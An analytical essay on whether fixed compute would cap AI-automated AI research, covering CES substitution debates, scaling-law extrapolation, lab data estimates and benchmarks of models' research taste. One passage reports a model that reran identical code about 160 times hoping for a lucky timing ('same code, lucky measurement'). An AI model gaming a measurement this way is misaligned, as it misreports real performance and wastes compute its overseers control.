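Jones's later work with Tonetti is less encouraging on this point. They model an economy that automates more of its tasks over the next 75 years, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than one. Growth accelerates, but by 2060 output is only 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. The scarce input in their model is human labour, not computation, so the 19% figure doesn't carry over to a lab. But the model is an example of a bottleneck that lasts for decades, even though firms have that time to find ways around it.

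In principle, labour could replace compute entirely if an unlimited number of AI researchers did the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. Davidson credits this example to Greenblatt, and neither of them thinks it could work in practice. AI researchers run on chips themselves, and simulating a training run in thought would take far more computation than running it.

Factories may also be a poor comparison because the manufacturing studies count workers but don't measure what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. In AI research, better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even on a fixed stock of chips.

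With a negative ρ, the CES function assumes that the scarcest input limits progress. Davidson's most important objection, by his own rough ranking, is that there may be several routes to much better AI, only one of which has to succeed. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, improve the software around finished models, or have models generate data to train their successors. Each route would have its own ρ, and a lab with abundant labour would choose the one that needed the least compute. AI Futures Project lists a similar shift in research directions among the reasons why progress might be faster than its model predicts. The objection requires at least one such route to go far enough. A lab that avoided compute-heavy experiments would soon find the improvements that don't need them, but it is an open question whether those add up to five orders of magnitude.

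Davidson also objects to the ceilings themselves, a reason he ranks almost as high. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today with today's chips. He finds a ceiling below 10× implausible, which rules out any ρ below −0.3, and doubts a ceiling below 30×, which would rule out any ρ below −0.2. He bases this view on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do, such as optimising every part of the software and stopping unpromising experiments early. He notes that a washing machine factory has much less to gain from that kind of effort.

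Davidson infers ρ from his sense of the ceiling, so his range for ρ isn't separate evidence that a tenfold speed-up is possible. It restates Aschenbrenner's judgement that it is hard to believe 100 million excellent researchers couldn't do ten times better. Davidson recognises that a sceptic can accept the low ceiling, and he thinks that position is worth exploring. The sceptic would say that existing labs already run sensible experiments on busy chips, and that perfect researchers would get perhaps three or five times as much out of those chips. The formula doesn't make this view unreasonable. Showing that it is wrong would take evidence about how much computation labs waste and how much they can learn from small experiments.

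Even if Davidson's range is right, it allows very different speed-ups. He writes that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 is small until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But with a thousand times the labour, a ρ of −0.2 gives a speed-up of 10 times and a ρ of 0 gives 32 times. If the million copies add only as much as a thousandfold increase in labour, Aschenbrenner's forecast just barely comes true at a ρ of −0.2.

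### The researcher with an abacus

Greenblatt raises a different objection, that the CES function treats labour and compute alike. If fixed compute limits the gains from extra labour, fixed labour must also limit the gains from extra compute. He imagines AI companies with all their present employees, but whose only compute is one man with an abacus. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, replacing the abacus with modern chips, which are many trillions of times faster, would speed up their research only about sixfold. That is plainly wrong, and Greenblatt suspects it is also wrong to use the same reasoning to predict, from today's labs, a low limit on the speed-up from extra labour.

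Davidson replied that equal weights would make no sense in the abacus example. The employees would have almost nothing to run their ideas on, so another employee would be worthless and compute would have nearly all the weight. He thinks equal weights are roughly right for existing labs, because these labs pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips. This answers the example as stated, but it also means that the ceiling of 6 follows from ρ only if labs are near the point where both inputs are equally scarce.

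Greenblatt's historical version of the argument is harder to answer. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the boom in neural networks. The number of people doing frontier research grew by only three or four orders of magnitude. If the two inputs are about equally scarce now and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been much scarcer than researchers in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by only about 1%. The formula also predicts that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and Greenblatt sees no sign of that. Davidson found the argument fairly convincing and took it as another reason to put ρ above −0.2.

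A sceptic could instead treat compute and labour differently. Greenblatt suggests a model in which more compute always helps, but labour multiplies the pace only up to some maximum, perhaps because researchers eventually can't design a given experiment any better. He finds this somewhat plausible, though he doubts the maximum is as low as ten. This model would be consistent with the abacus and the history since 2012, and would still limit what automated researchers could do.

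Another way to defend the low ceiling is to change what K measures. Total compute has grown enormously, but so have the largest training runs. Davidson concedes that the historical argument loses much of its force if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which each use a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the compute in those runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate σ from the records of four AI labs and find that labour replaces compute easily if K is total research compute, but poorly if K is the number of near-frontier experiments.

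## Whether small experiments can replace large ones

A fixed stock of chips can run many experiments on small models or a few on large ones. How much a lab could gain from extra researchers depends on how much they can learn about large models by training small ones.

Aschenbrenner first replies to the objection that automated researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments. He says in Situational Awareness that most AI research already works this way, with researchers testing ideas at small scale and extrapolating. He expects automated researchers to run far more of these tests and use large ones sparingly. They could skip the compute-intensive checks that labs make on small improvements. They could also work on unhobbling, which improves a finished model without repeating pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

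### How a scaling law works

Researchers extrapolate with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. E is a floor, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the other letters from small training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, and if a lab always divides its computation between N and D in the best way, the formula shortens to:

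loss = E + k/C^g

Here C is the number of calculations, k is a constant and g determines how quickly more computation helps.

For small Transformers, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a g of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9. A run of 10¹⁵ calculations reaches a loss of about 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor. A hundred times the computation divides that excess by 100^0.093, or about 1.5. This leaves 2.2, so the formula predicts a loss of 4.1 at 10¹⁷ calculations. Repeating the step gives 3.3 at 10¹⁹ and 2.8 at 10²¹, which is a million times the computation of the original run.

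Suppose a new optimiser lowers the loss at 10¹⁵ calculations from 5.3 to 5.2. The old optimiser would need about 1.4 times the computation to match it. If g is the same for both, the saving is the same at every size, so two small runs are enough to measure it. Now suppose another change makes no difference at 10¹⁵ calculations but raises g from 0.093 to 0.103. With ten times the computation, the loss is only 0.06 lower than the old design's. With a million times the computation, the old design would need more than four times as many calculations to match the new one. A researcher who tested both changes only at 10¹⁵ calculations would keep the optimiser and reject the change that helps more at large sizes.

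### Predicting large runs from small ones

Several projects in 2026 checked such predictions against larger runs. Marin Community, which develops language models in the open, registered a forecast in advance for a run of 10²³ calculations. According to the documentation for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model in the series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less computation than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of five models to within 1%, for runs up to 113 times larger than any used in the fit. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted losses for language models of up to seven billion parameters on new mixtures of text, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

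These small errors matter because the differences researchers want to detect are also small. On the example curve above, an error of 0.2% at 10²³ calculations is equivalent to misjudging the computation by about 9%, and an error of 1% is equivalent to misjudging it by a factor of about 1.5. With a forecast as accurate as Marin's, researchers could detect a change that saves a fifth of the computation, but they could easily miss it if the forecast were 1% off.

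Judging a new idea is also harder than predicting the results of a known recipe. Marin's team forecast the loss for one recipe, which came with rules for adjusting its settings as the models grew. A lab testing a new design has to work out those rules too. It may also have to extrapolate further, since a run of 10²⁶ calculations is a thousand times larger than Marin's largest. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶.

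Many researchers distrust scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute the problem to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger models, up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. They found a law with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

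This helps Aschenbrenner's case. Few researchers try hundreds of settings for every idea, but the work is more tedious than compute-intensive. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Automated researchers could tune every small experiment thoroughly, and here their labour would replace compute.

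Long extrapolations remain risky even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate sets of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the tested sizes and diverged at larger ones, mostly because their estimates of the floor differed. On the example curve, the floor already makes up two thirds of the predicted loss at 10²¹ calculations. At large enough scales, a comparison of two designs therefore depends mainly on uncertain estimates of their floors.

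Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they revisited whether a Transformer should apply normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model in a manageable range, before or after the main operations of each layer. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on applying it before. Their small experiments used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and the accepted design also did better at the sizes they tested. But the rejected design appeared to win at some larger size if they let each design have its own floor, though not if they assumed a common one. They chose the accepted design partly because it was easier to tune. That seems sensible, but they already knew which design the field had chosen, whereas a lab testing a new idea would have no such answer to check against.

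Experiments on training data are harder still. Models that train on the same text and reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so a researcher who changes only the model can rely on the loss. But models trained on different text can reach the same loss and differ in ability. *InfoLaw* accurately predicts the loss for new mixtures of text, which doesn't establish which mixture produces the most capable model. Researchers could measure abilities directly, but Marin Community reports that scores on standard tests stay near chance for models trained with less than about 10²¹ calculations, even though the probabilities that models give to the right answers improve smoothly. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of test tasks improve predictably with scale.

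### What past innovations cost

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Transformer. He says its inventors trained it on eight chips for a few days. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, confirms the number of chips and estimates that all the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than a millionth as many as a training run of 10²⁶.

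The experiment was large by the standards of 2017, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a trend in which the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² calculations in 2023. The trend implies about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 2017, less than a tenth of what the Transformer's inventors used. A few projects that year used far more than the trend, but the Transformer is still a poor example of a discovery made far below the frontier, because its inventors had enough chips to train full-sized models for their day.

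Barnett's wider survey supports Aschenbrenner better. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop because they produce the same results as earlier methods, only faster. Researchers can check this without training a whole model, although they may need many chips for a short time.

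Barnett finds that, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, the typical published innovation used a shrinking fraction of a large training run. We would expect this if researchers could keep learning from experiments that were getting smaller relative to large training runs.

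The survey counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. It leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests at larger sizes, which may have used much more compute. Barnett also had no access to closed labs' secret methods, and the survey gives a minor speed-up the same weight as the Transformer. The survey shows that researchers can often find and describe a useful idea with little compute, but it is much weaker evidence of how much compute they need to find out which ideas are worth using in the next frontier model.

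### 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 GPT-4-sized experiments in a year assumes that effective compute first grows by five orders of magnitude. A cluster that took three months to train GPT-4 could train it four times a year. With 100,000 times the effective compute, it could train it 400,000 times a year, so his 100,000 experiments would take a quarter of the cluster's time.

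Only two to three of those OOMs come from chips, which on their own would allow 400 to 4,000 such runs a year. The rest come from better algorithms, which have to reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for final training runs. This could happen if researchers are content to keep training models of GPT-4's ability with less and less compute.

Hardware on the necessary scale is plausible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a single data-centre campus could by then support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by the usual estimate, so the same computing power could support 500 to 15,000 runs of its size. A network of campuses at the top of Epoch AI's range could support 100,000 such runs, even without better algorithms.

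However, if a lab used the whole cluster for three months to train its next model, a GPT-4-sized experiment would use 1/400,000 of the cluster's annual effective compute and 1/100,000 of the new model's effective training compute. The number of experiments is impressive only if researchers can extrapolate the results across those five orders of magnitude. By comparison, Marin's forecast covered about two and a half.

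### Gains that grow with scale

The best reason to doubt that small experiments can replace large ones is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ calculations. It needed 29 times as much at a lower loss, and about 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets.

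The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the paper reconstructs up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. For the smallest models, all the improvements since LSTMs combined increase efficiency by a factor of less than 100. Epoch AI's estimate for the same period, which is based on much larger models, is a factor of 22,000.

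These results come from Transformers and LSTMs with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying them to large models also requires a long extrapolation. The experimenters tuned the learning rate for each size, but they acknowledge that a wider search might find settings that narrow the gap. Lourie and colleagues' findings about tuning make that a serious possibility, particularly for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up.

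Even if the results are right, a lab with only small models would have noticed the Transformer's 7.9-fold gain and kept the design. It would have underestimated how much the design would eventually help.

The Chinchilla rebalancing is a more worrying case. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from their experiments that labs should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of text. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the two should grow at the same rate. Both rules are about equally efficient over the range that OpenAI tested, but at 2023 compute budgets, OpenAI's rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the learning rate.

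Aschenbrenner cites this episode as an example of how simple a breakthrough can be, since the fix amounted to correcting a bug. More careful researchers might have caught the mistake without more chips. But the people who made it were among the best in the field and were extrapolating with scaling laws, and it still took larger experiments to expose it.

There may also be methods that make small models worse but large ones better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises this possibility without naming an example. A lab would have no reason to pursue such a method after a bad result in a small test, so a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of these methods.

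Small experiments can also mislead when researchers test each idea separately. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes between an LSTM and a modern Transformer gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement. Together, the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, about a third less in orders of magnitude. If a lab saved up its discoveries for a few large training runs, as Aschenbrenner suggests, it could expect each batch to yield less than the separate gains would predict, unless it had also tested the discoveries in combination.

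### Looking only for large gains

According to Aschenbrenner, labs use a lot of compute to confirm small gains before the final run for their yearly flagship model. He thinks that a lab could ignore these gains during an intelligence explosion and pursue big ones. Big gains are easier to detect. On the example curve, doubling efficiency lowers the loss at 10²³ calculations by 1.5%, while a 10% gain lowers it by only 0.2%. Crude tests that use little compute will often be enough to detect the doubling.

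Large gains are rare, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most individual changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and many by less than a factor of 1.5. Reaching five OOMs would take almost 17 doublings, or about 28 improvements by a factor of 1.5, even if they combined perfectly. Automated researchers might find more large gains than people have, but a lab that ignored smaller gains would be depending on that.

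Aschenbrenner also thought automated researchers might find a way to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, to gain a couple of OOMs without a large pretraining run. Human researchers soon used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or one OOM, although reasoning models cost more to run.

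Such experiments still need a model that is good enough to show the effect. If scores on tests of ability stay near chance below 10²¹ calculations, as in Marin's models, a lab can't learn much from reinforcement learning on models trained with less. But 10²¹ is only a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, and the lab can use one pretrained model for many experiments. This makes unhobbling attractive to a lab that is short of chips. Barnett notes that developers are using more and more compute for reinforcement learning itself, so the advantage may not last.

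### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

In his article for Forethought, Davidson considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. On this view, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage, because the experiments have to become more ambitious as the final model does, and a lab can run no more of them than before.

A lab may be able to afford many informative experiments. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, excluding final training runs, would have paid for 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as all the final runs combined. If an informative experiment had to cost ten times as much, OpenAI could have afforded 90.

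Davidson first answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a lab's compute. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments. He sees no sign of a slowdown, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* likewise finds no clear fall in the rate of progress after the Transformer appeared in 2017.

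This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, in which no amount of extra labour can make up for missing near-frontier experiments, but it is weaker against a milder form. Greenblatt estimates that the number of researchers at the frontier grew at least a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025. Their work may have made up for a growing shortage of these experiments. The leading labs also own a larger share of the world's chips than before, so near-frontier experiments may have become much less scarce for them than for the world as a whole.

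Measured progress may also stay steady while discovery slows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of the same size, even though nobody has discovered anything new. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress. If much of the past decade's progress was like this, researchers could have been finding fewer ideas without the measured rate falling.

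### Two estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 observations of one lab in one year. They did not measure algorithmic progress. Instead, they looked at how the labs responded to prices, assuming that each lab chose the cheapest mix of employees and research compute for the research it wanted to do. In a CES function, this implies:

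ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and the labs respond by using about 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. If they hardly change the amount of compute per employee, σ is close to zero.

In their first model, every unit of research compute counts equally, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would replace each other so easily that fixed compute would not cap progress. In the second model, compute matters only through the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, measured as research compute divided by training compute, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra researchers are useless without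 more experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute falls to a quarter of its price, and a lab increases its research compute per employee 32-fold. This large increase relative to the fall in price implies a σ of 2.5. Now suppose that the lab's training runs also grew 100-fold over the same period, and that researchers need experiments at a fixed fraction of that size. Each experiment then costs 25 times as much, and the lab runs about a third as many per employee. That reduction is small relative to the rise in cost, which implies a σ of about 0.35. The two estimates differ, even though the lab bought the same amount of compute, because the second assumes that the experiments researchers need grow with the frontier.

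The two estimates have very different consequences for Aschenbrenner's argument. If σ were exactly zero, the automated researchers would not speed up progress at all. Whitfill and Wu also calculate a larger standard error that allows for mistakes in the data. Two of these standard errors above the second estimate, σ is still only about 0.74. With equal weights, the speed-up could then be at most about 7, which is less than ten.

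Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes to the data:

| Data | σ if all research compute counts | σ if only near-frontier experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second estimate stays near or below zero throughout, but the first falls below 1 when compute prices are calculated differently. Counting better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute lowers the estimate, because the labs' purchases then look like a weaker response to a larger price change. A σ of 0.89 would rule out unlimited acceleration but still leave ample room for the acceleration Aschenbrenner predicts. With equal weights, progress could speed up by a factor of more than 300 at most, and a thousandfold increase in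 labour would speed it up about 16 times.

The data are poor because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later analysis of the same company suggests that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. A wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio varied, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit (it explains 98% of the variation) is much less impressive than it looks.

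Whitfill and Wu's other figures also involve a lot of guesswork. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. Reliable wage data come only from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones, so they filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They inferred which chips each lab used and took the price from cloud rental rates. They also treated all employees as equally skilled, although Aschenbrenner's argument is about automated researchers much better and faster than people.

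Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models in their paper. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. This result is a reason to take near-frontier experiments seriously, but it rests on 27 observations and an assumed ratio, so it is far from a measurement of how scarce those experiments are.

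The second model also leaves open a way for Aschenbrenner to be right. It includes a number, x, for how well researchers extrapolate. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the run itself, x is 1,000, and the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant because they assume AI systems extrapolate no better than people. If automated researchers could raise x tenfold, progress could become ten times faster even with a σ of zero, as long as labour was abundant. To do that, they would have to learn as much from experiments a tenth of the present size as human researchers learn from today's. Forecasts like Marin's would not count towards the increase, because people can already make them.

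## Better research judgement and fewer wasted runs

Automated researchers could also get more out of experiments without making them smaller. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that they would waste fewer runs on mistakes and have better research taste, meaning the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and predict their results. Avoiding mistakes mostly takes care and time, and a lab with millions of automated researchers would have plenty of both. Good taste is harder to get, because adding more researchers with mediocre judgement doesn't produce it.

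### How much computation labs waste

Aschenbrenner imagines a thousand automated researchers spending the equivalent of a month checking the code for one experiment before it starts. Colleagues he asked at AI labs agreed that most projects could easily save 3x to 10x of their compute if researchers avoided silly bugs, got things right on the first try and ran only the experiments that would teach them the most.

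That last condition depends on research taste, so the estimate already covers both parts of his argument. Multiplying it by a further gain from better taste would count some of the savings twice.

To see how the savings combine, suppose a lab runs 100 experiments of equal size. Bugs or bad settings ruin 30. Another 35 work properly but test ideas whose results a good researcher could have predicted. Another 20 test ideas that turn out not to help, which a careful researcher could tell a quarter of the way through each run. The other 15 succeed.

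| Improvement | Computation still needed | Saving from this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| No ruined runs | 70 | 1.4x |
| No predictable experiments | 35 | 2x |
| Stopping failures early | 20 | 1.75x |

Each saving applies to what the previous one left over, so together they multiply to a factor of five, and the lab could do five times as many projects on the same chips. But it still needs the 15 successful runs, so even if its researchers could recognise every failure in advance, the saving would be at most 100/15, or 6.7x. A tenfold saving would be possible only if 90% of the lab's experiment compute went to runs, or parts of runs, that a perfect researcher would skip.

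Fixing bugs contributes little to this total unless bugs are very common. They would have to ruin two thirds of all computation for their elimination to save a factor of three. Labs usually find most of their bugs in small runs, before they start the large ones. If a few large experiments use most of the computation, a 3x to 10x saving on most projects could therefore be a much smaller saving on most of the computation.

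A lab can also make this kind of saving only once. In Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, Davidson imagines a sceptic who grants that researchers will eventually perfect their experiments. The sceptic argues that progress will then slow, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and finding them requires more experiments.

The AI models of 2026 have sometimes added to the waste. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model had to make a program run faster. After it had finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping that random variation would give a faster time. Its notes included "same code, lucky measurement". A lab that wanted its automated researchers to use less compute would first have to train them out of this habit.

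### The intern and the senior researcher

Aschenbrenner's main example of research taste comes from an intern at a leading lab. For months, the intern suggested experiments, and the supervisor, a senior researcher, replied that there was no need to run them because the result was already predictable. Aschenbrenner attributes the supervisor's intuition to years of trying things out on models. He thinks automated researchers could easily do better, since they could study every experiment the lab had run and train to predict the outcomes of millions more.

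The story shows that senior researchers save computation by turning experiments down, but it doesn't show how often they are right, because nobody runs the experiments they reject. If the supervisor turned down a good idea, neither the supervisor nor the person who proposed it would find out. The supervisor's intuition also came from years of experiments, all of which used chips.

Situational Awareness also cites the AI researcher Jason Wei on "yolo runs", in which someone sets dozens of experimental details by intuition and gets them right on the first try. Wei calls the people who can do this "surely 10-100x AI researchers". That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and some of these researchers may have been lucky. If many researchers gamble on large runs, a few will succeed by chance and get a reputation for intuition.

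Forethought's article reports that the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster AI would progress if a company's researchers were all as good as its top employee, rather than all as good as its median employee. Their median answer was six times faster.

This suggests that ability matters a lot, even within the human range. But not everyone at a real lab is a median researcher, and the best people already have a large say in which experiments it runs. Replacing everyone with copies of the top employee would therefore speed up the lab by less than six times. The question also covers every skill that makes a researcher good, including coding and engineering. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up requires automated researchers to be better than the best employee, or to make up the difference through their numbers and speed.

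### Predicting results without running the experiment

Researchers have started to test whether AI models can do what the intern's supervisor did. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models read about two research ideas from published papers and picked the one they expected had worked better. Leading models in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even when a program looked up related papers for them. But a model fine-tuned on the results of past research did well above chance and beat human experts.

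By October 2026, models without such training were much better at a similar task. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing the solutions to eight past data-science competitions and could analyse 269 of them. They gave five models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and asked for the new score. The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

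Even this moderate accuracy could save a lot of computation. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. A lab with 20 candidate ideas could run only the top-ranked one and get most of the benefit of running all 20.

The predictions were probably easier than those a lab needs, though. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so that the results would vary widely. A lab's researchers choose among ideas that all look promising, and these are harder to tell apart. The competitions were also public and used small models. Accuracy varied greatly between them, with R² for Opus 5.5 ranging from 0.94 for recognising toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

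All five models also underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. An unsure forecaster should make predictions closer to the average, so this does not by itself count against Aschenbrenner's plan of looking only for big gains. The reported figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, which means its large predictions were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

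Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide good support for Aschenbrenner's suggestion that automated researchers could learn from all of a lab's past experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, they gathered records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new experiments by how well they would turn out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments on the same system. Records from other systems also helped, but less.

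The records made more difference than the choice of model or the amount of thinking. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them. Having a model think as hard as possible raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised the score to 0.89 even with little thinking.

This helps Aschenbrenner's argument in one way, because a leading lab has far more records than Wang and colleagues did, and an automated researcher could read all of them, which no person could. But if good predictions depend mostly on past experiments, a lab can't get them just by adding research labour. Records may also lose value as research moves on to new methods. In one case, experiments on other systems suggested that a change to the optimiser would help, but the target system already used a similar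 optimiser and the change made it worse. A simple statistical method that relied on the most similar records got this wrong, while Opus 5 predicted it correctly without any records.

Better predictions led to only modestly better research. Wang and colleagues let a model choose 24 experiments in several rounds, using what it had learned so far. Starting with records from the same system increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%. The model without records could still learn from its own results, which probably narrowed the gap.

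### Measuring taste in hours of computation

Unlike these tests, the one designed in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computation good taste saves. The paper defines taste in experiments as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who reaches the same result as an expert in half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. This multiplier is almost exactly the quantity in Aschenbrenner's claim that automated researchers could use compute at least ten times more effectively.

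The test has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs all the code, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research taste. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline.

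Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach an equally good result. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled every three months. If that continued, a model would reach ten times the experts' level a little over six months after Opus 5.5.

However, the quality of the models' final results has grown much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of accelerating. Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert makes most of the progress in the first ten hours and very little in the next 30. A slightly better model might pass the expert's final score after ten hours, which would give it a multiplier of four even if it ended up only a little ahead. A lab that wants the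 best result from its chips would care more about the final score.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can make up for less compute. They did not let Claude Opus 5.0 wait idly for an experiment to finish until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments). With this rule, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, and the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. If the gain is real, it is the kind of substitution Aschenbrenner expects, but he has in mind a thousand times more thinking, and nobody knows whether the gains would continue that far.

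The models still had obvious weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. It also combined several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, so it missed much of the compute saving from early stopping. Automated researchers might score higher if they improved these habits, even if their ideas were no better.

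A frontier lab's work differs from these tasks in ways that could reduce the multiplier. Each task came with a quick and reliable score, whereas a lab's researchers often have to decide how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. The test also gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. And it covers only experiments that fit on one chip and run one after another.

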